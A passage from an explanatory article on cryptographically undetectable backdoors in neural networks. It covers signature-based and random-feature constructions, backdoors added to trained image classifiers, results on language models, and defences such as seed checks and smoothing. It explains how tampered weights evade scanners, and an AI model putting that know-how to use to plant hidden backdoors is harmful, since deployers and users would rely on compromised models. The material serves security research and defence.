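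This kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier. Assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. More canary prompts don't help, because finding a triggered input would mean forging a signature. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help either, because they don't let the tester sign a new one.

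A tester who reads the weights has a better chance of detecting the backdoor, because the signature check is part of the network and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it. An engineer who recognised the check could reject the model without finding a trigger. Trigger inversion would still fail, because it has to find an input that activates the backdoor.

Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training does not change it. A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that nothing changed.

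### Random numbers that look honest

The second 2022 construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. Training leaves these weights fixed and adjusts only how much each unit counts towards the answer.

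A dishonest trainer follows the method exactly, except that it draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution built around a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to an input shifts every unit's total by about half a cycle of the cosine, apart from whole cycles, which make no difference. The effect follows from a simple identity:

**cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)**

A unit that gave 0.81 now gives about −0.81. All the units change sign together, so the model's answer flips from "reject" to "approve".

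To detect the tampering, a tester would have to distinguish ordinary random weights from weights that cluster at evenly spaced values along an unknown direction. This problem, called continuous learning with errors, is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on these lattice problems being hard.

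Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Its proof assumes it is computationally hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting extra variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few of the inputs.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that they had built the Fourier version with two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. A few tests can't show that no other test would detect the backdoor, and the team did not try to reproduce the part of the proof that covers all possible tests. The work does show that an attacker wouldn't need specialised cryptographic software.

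Outsiders can also exploit the backdoor in the Fourier construction, which makes it less useful to an attacker. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover the secret pattern and reuse it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider doesn't need the pattern, because efficient methods can find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's trigger.

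### Hiding from testers with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for networks with many layers. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix to produce a smaller set of m numbers. The matrix entries come from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.
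- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The second condition excludes many common designs. An ordinary ReLU can erase the difference between two inputs by turning both into zero. A classifier that reduces hundreds of internal values to ten classes also discards information.

The attacker picks a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one for each input number, and draws a first layer that almost cancels the pattern out. The rest of the training is unchanged. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is then at most:

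**C × √(m/n), apart from logarithmic factors**

Suppose a network reduces a picture of a million pixels to 100 numbers. Then √(m/n) is 0.01, and a tester with that advantage would be right 50.5% of the time. Including the logarithmic factor raises the advantage to about 0.03, and the tester would be right about 51.5% of the time. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant C, so these figures show only the rough scale.

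One simple test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, because the tampering slightly lowers the total. The drop is hard to detect. In the million-pixel example, the total would average 100 million for a clean model and about 100 less for a backdoored one, but chance alone makes both totals vary by about 14,000. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this test still achieves an advantage of the order of √(m/n), so the bound is close to the best possible. An advantage of 0.01 is almost useless for scanning models, although it would be unacceptable in an encryption scheme.

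The backdoor's owner can add the secret pattern to any input to create a collision, which is a pair of different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. Collisions could cause false or missed matches in a system that compares images by the model's outputs. The owner has little choice over the second input because the pattern is fixed, and can't use the backdoor to make a language model write a chosen sentence.

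The strength of the backdoor compares the owner with everyone else. It is the smallest difference between outputs that an efficient outsider can find, divided by the largest difference the owner gets with the secret pattern. Apart from hidden factors, the theorem guarantees a strength of at least:

**2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))**

Here β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. In the million-pixel example, 2^(n/m) has more than 3,000 digits. The proof assumes that the computer stores the weights precisely enough for this to matter. Rounding them to 16 bits would spoil such an exact cancellation, so the real advantage would be far smaller.

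Hiding the backdoor in this way requires no hardness assumption, but preventing outsiders from using it requires one. Someone with unlimited time could find the secret pattern by trying every possibility. The proof that nobody can find it efficiently assumes that lattice problems of the kind used in the Fourier construction are hard.

The demonstration was much smaller than the example above. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Without the hidden factors, the formulas allow a tester an advantage of 0.57 and guarantee a strength well below 1, so they provide no useful guarantee at that size. The secret pattern still produced outputs much closer together than those of two random pictures of ankle boots. The team left calculating the actual total variation distance to future work.

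In another test, a single layer reduced 100 inputs to 10 numbers. The secret pattern gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search methods got the length down only to 0.03. However, the statistical guarantee does not cover a cancellation this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient testers would still fail to detect the backdoor, but they have not proved this.

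A developer could also use this technique legitimately, by keeping the secret pattern as proof that it trained the model, since nobody else could efficiently produce such a pattern. Checking the claim would take only two queries.

### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

In most networks in use, training has changed the original random weights in every layer. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, therefore start with a trained image classifier. They add a weak signal along secret directions in its last layers and cover it with random noise. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has only the noise added. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, any efficient test's advantage over guessing which model is which approaches zero as the layers get wider.

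Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training wouldn't produce a model like the noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the copy gives practically the same answers as the original, so a detector would be wrong to flag it. The objection still matters in practice. A scanner that could recognise the added noise would flag both the backdoored model and the noisy copy, but a company would lose little by rejecting both, since honest publishers have little reason to add such noise.

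The next table shows the results, in percent, for three types of network on three sets of images. The last column shows the attack success rate after the defender fine-tuned the last layers on a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set.

| Images | Network | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | ConvNet | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
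| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ConvNet | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | ConvNet | 88.6 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
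| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The backdoor lowered the accuracy of the ConvNet and ResNet-18 models by an average of 5.7 to 9.1 points. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told those models from the noisy copies by running a standard test. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow and gives no figure for any particular size. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable in these models. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points, so an accuracy test would be much less useful for them.

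Existing detectors did badly, with an average advantage of 0.12 across Neural Cleanse and two newer methods. The best of them, UNICORN, reached 0.50 in two of the nine settings and 0.10 or less in five. Each setting had only ten pairs of models, so the individual figures are rough. Fine-tuning was also unreliable, nearly eliminating some backdoors but leaving others intact.

Eggen and colleagues strengthen a direction that the classifier has already learned for telling two classes apart, rather than planting a random one, reasoning that this will look like normal learning. In 16 tests with everyday and medical images, triggered images fooled the backdoored models between 85% and 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. But many of the triggers already worked without a backdoor. On one vision transformer, the trigger made the clean model classify cars as trucks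 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the backdoored model.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is impractical but have no proof. One obstacle to a proof is that nobody has described mathematically how the weights of normally trained networks are distributed. The conjecture applies only to a tester who has no clean model for comparison.

### Language models

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box hiding to some language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was rewritten. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, even the honest models in that proof must contain obfuscated circuits. The proof therefore doesn't cover language models trained in the usual way, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use.

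Draguns and colleagues, also in 2024, built cryptographic functions into transformer language models. Without the key, nobody can efficiently activate the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Eggen and colleagues note that this is weaker than full white-box undetectability. A tester who cannot trigger such a backdoor may still recognise that the model contains something unusual, as with the signature check.

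Even after the 2026 proofs, it is still an open question whether an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from every efficient white-box tester. A standard language model doesn't meet the conditions of Bogdanov and colleagues' proof, because training changes its first layer. Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They leave open whether a suitable trigger exists for text, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts as they can pixels.

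### Why scanning can still be useful

Each of these theorems shows that an attacker who follows a particular method, on a particular kind of network, can avoid detection. Other backdoors may still leave traces, so scanning can still be useful. Microsoft's scanner and several weight-only methods found most of the backdoors in their developers' tests, usually because poisoned training had left memorised text or a strong pattern in the weights.

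Many attackers also lack the control that the proofs require. Someone who slips poisoned documents into a public dataset can't edit the finished weights or choose how the developer draws random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because earlier research had found statistical traces of such poisoning.

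Hiding the backdoor can also restrict what an attacker gets. In the 2026 theorem, the attacker gets a collision between two inputs, which is much less useful to most criminals than insecure code or a stolen password. A scanner that forced attackers to accept such limits would be worth having, even if it never caught the most careful ones.

The theorems do rule out a scanner that can reliably tell whether any given model has a backdoor. Under the hardness assumption, any efficient test that passes nearly all honest Fourier-feature networks must also pass nearly all the backdoored ones. A high detection rate on known attacks doesn't change this, because the test set contains only backdoors that somebody knew how to make.

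### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a user can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists, even if the backdoor is undetectable. The paper's methods need only black-box access and draw on random self-reducibility, in which a user works out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions.

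Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, with numbers that wrap around to 0 after 99, like hours on a clock. The user wants the answer for 5 without giving the model 5 itself, which might be a trigger. The user picks a random number, say 12, and asks the model about 12 and 17 (5 + 12). The correct answers would be 36 and 51, and subtracting 36 from 51 gives 15, the answer for 5.

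Each of the two questions is random on its own, so the attacker can't arrange for either to be a trigger. If the model is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2ε. If ε is small, repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error less likely.

The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. Multiplication by three has a simple structure. Summarising a contract has no obvious equivalent, because nobody knows how to reconstruct the right summary from answers to random prompts.

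Smoothing requires less structure. The user runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise, and averages the outputs. The 2022 paper proved that a sufficiently small change to the input then cannot change the averaged output much, whatever the model contains. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that changes the input by more than the proof covers.

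Both methods run the model extra times for every answer, so a company would have to use them while the model is serving users. They could protect against a backdoor that a load-time check had missed.

### What makes defence possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines which kinds of function are defendable against backdoors. In its setup, the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick the one that is easiest to hide.

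Without limits on computation, defending a class of functions against backdoors is exactly as hard as learning it, or working out an unknown function from examples. With realistic limits, defence is strictly easier than learning, so a defender can protect some functions that no efficient method could learn. However, defence becomes impossible when the functions are complex enough to support obfuscation, in which an attacker scrambles the model's calculations so that the defender can't tell what they do.

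This suggests that how well a defence can work depends on what the model can compute as well as on how good the scanner is. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, which makes defence harder against an attacker who can set the weights freely. An attacker who has to rely on normal training might not be able to produce an obfuscated program, but the theorem doesn't settle that case.

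### Controlling the random numbers

In both the Fourier construction and the 2026 theorem, the attacker changes only how the training program draws its random numbers. A customer who controls that step can prevent either attack without needing to detect a backdoor.

Asking the trainer to reveal the random numbers afterwards isn't enough, because tampered numbers look like properly drawn ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three alternatives: the customer could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

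For these two constructions, the customer could also check the result quickly. It could give the trainer a seed, a starting value from which a standard program generates all the random numbers. Training doesn't change the random layer, so the customer could regenerate the layer on delivery and compare it with the one in the file. A publisher with many users could take the seed from a public source that it can't influence, such as a lottery draw, so that anyone could repeat the comparison.

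Most networks would take more work to check, because training changes all their layers and the customer would need evidence that the whole training run followed the agreed steps. Cryptographic proofs can provide this evidence, but producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself. Signed training records take less computation, but the customer has to trust whoever signs them or the hardware.

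Generating the random numbers honestly also wouldn't stop the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, which alters a classifier after training. To rule that out, the customer would need proof that the delivered weights are exactly the ones the training run produced. A bank that relies on an outside company to choose the data and the training method has no agreed procedure to check against. Goldwasser and colleagues leave this harder case to future work.
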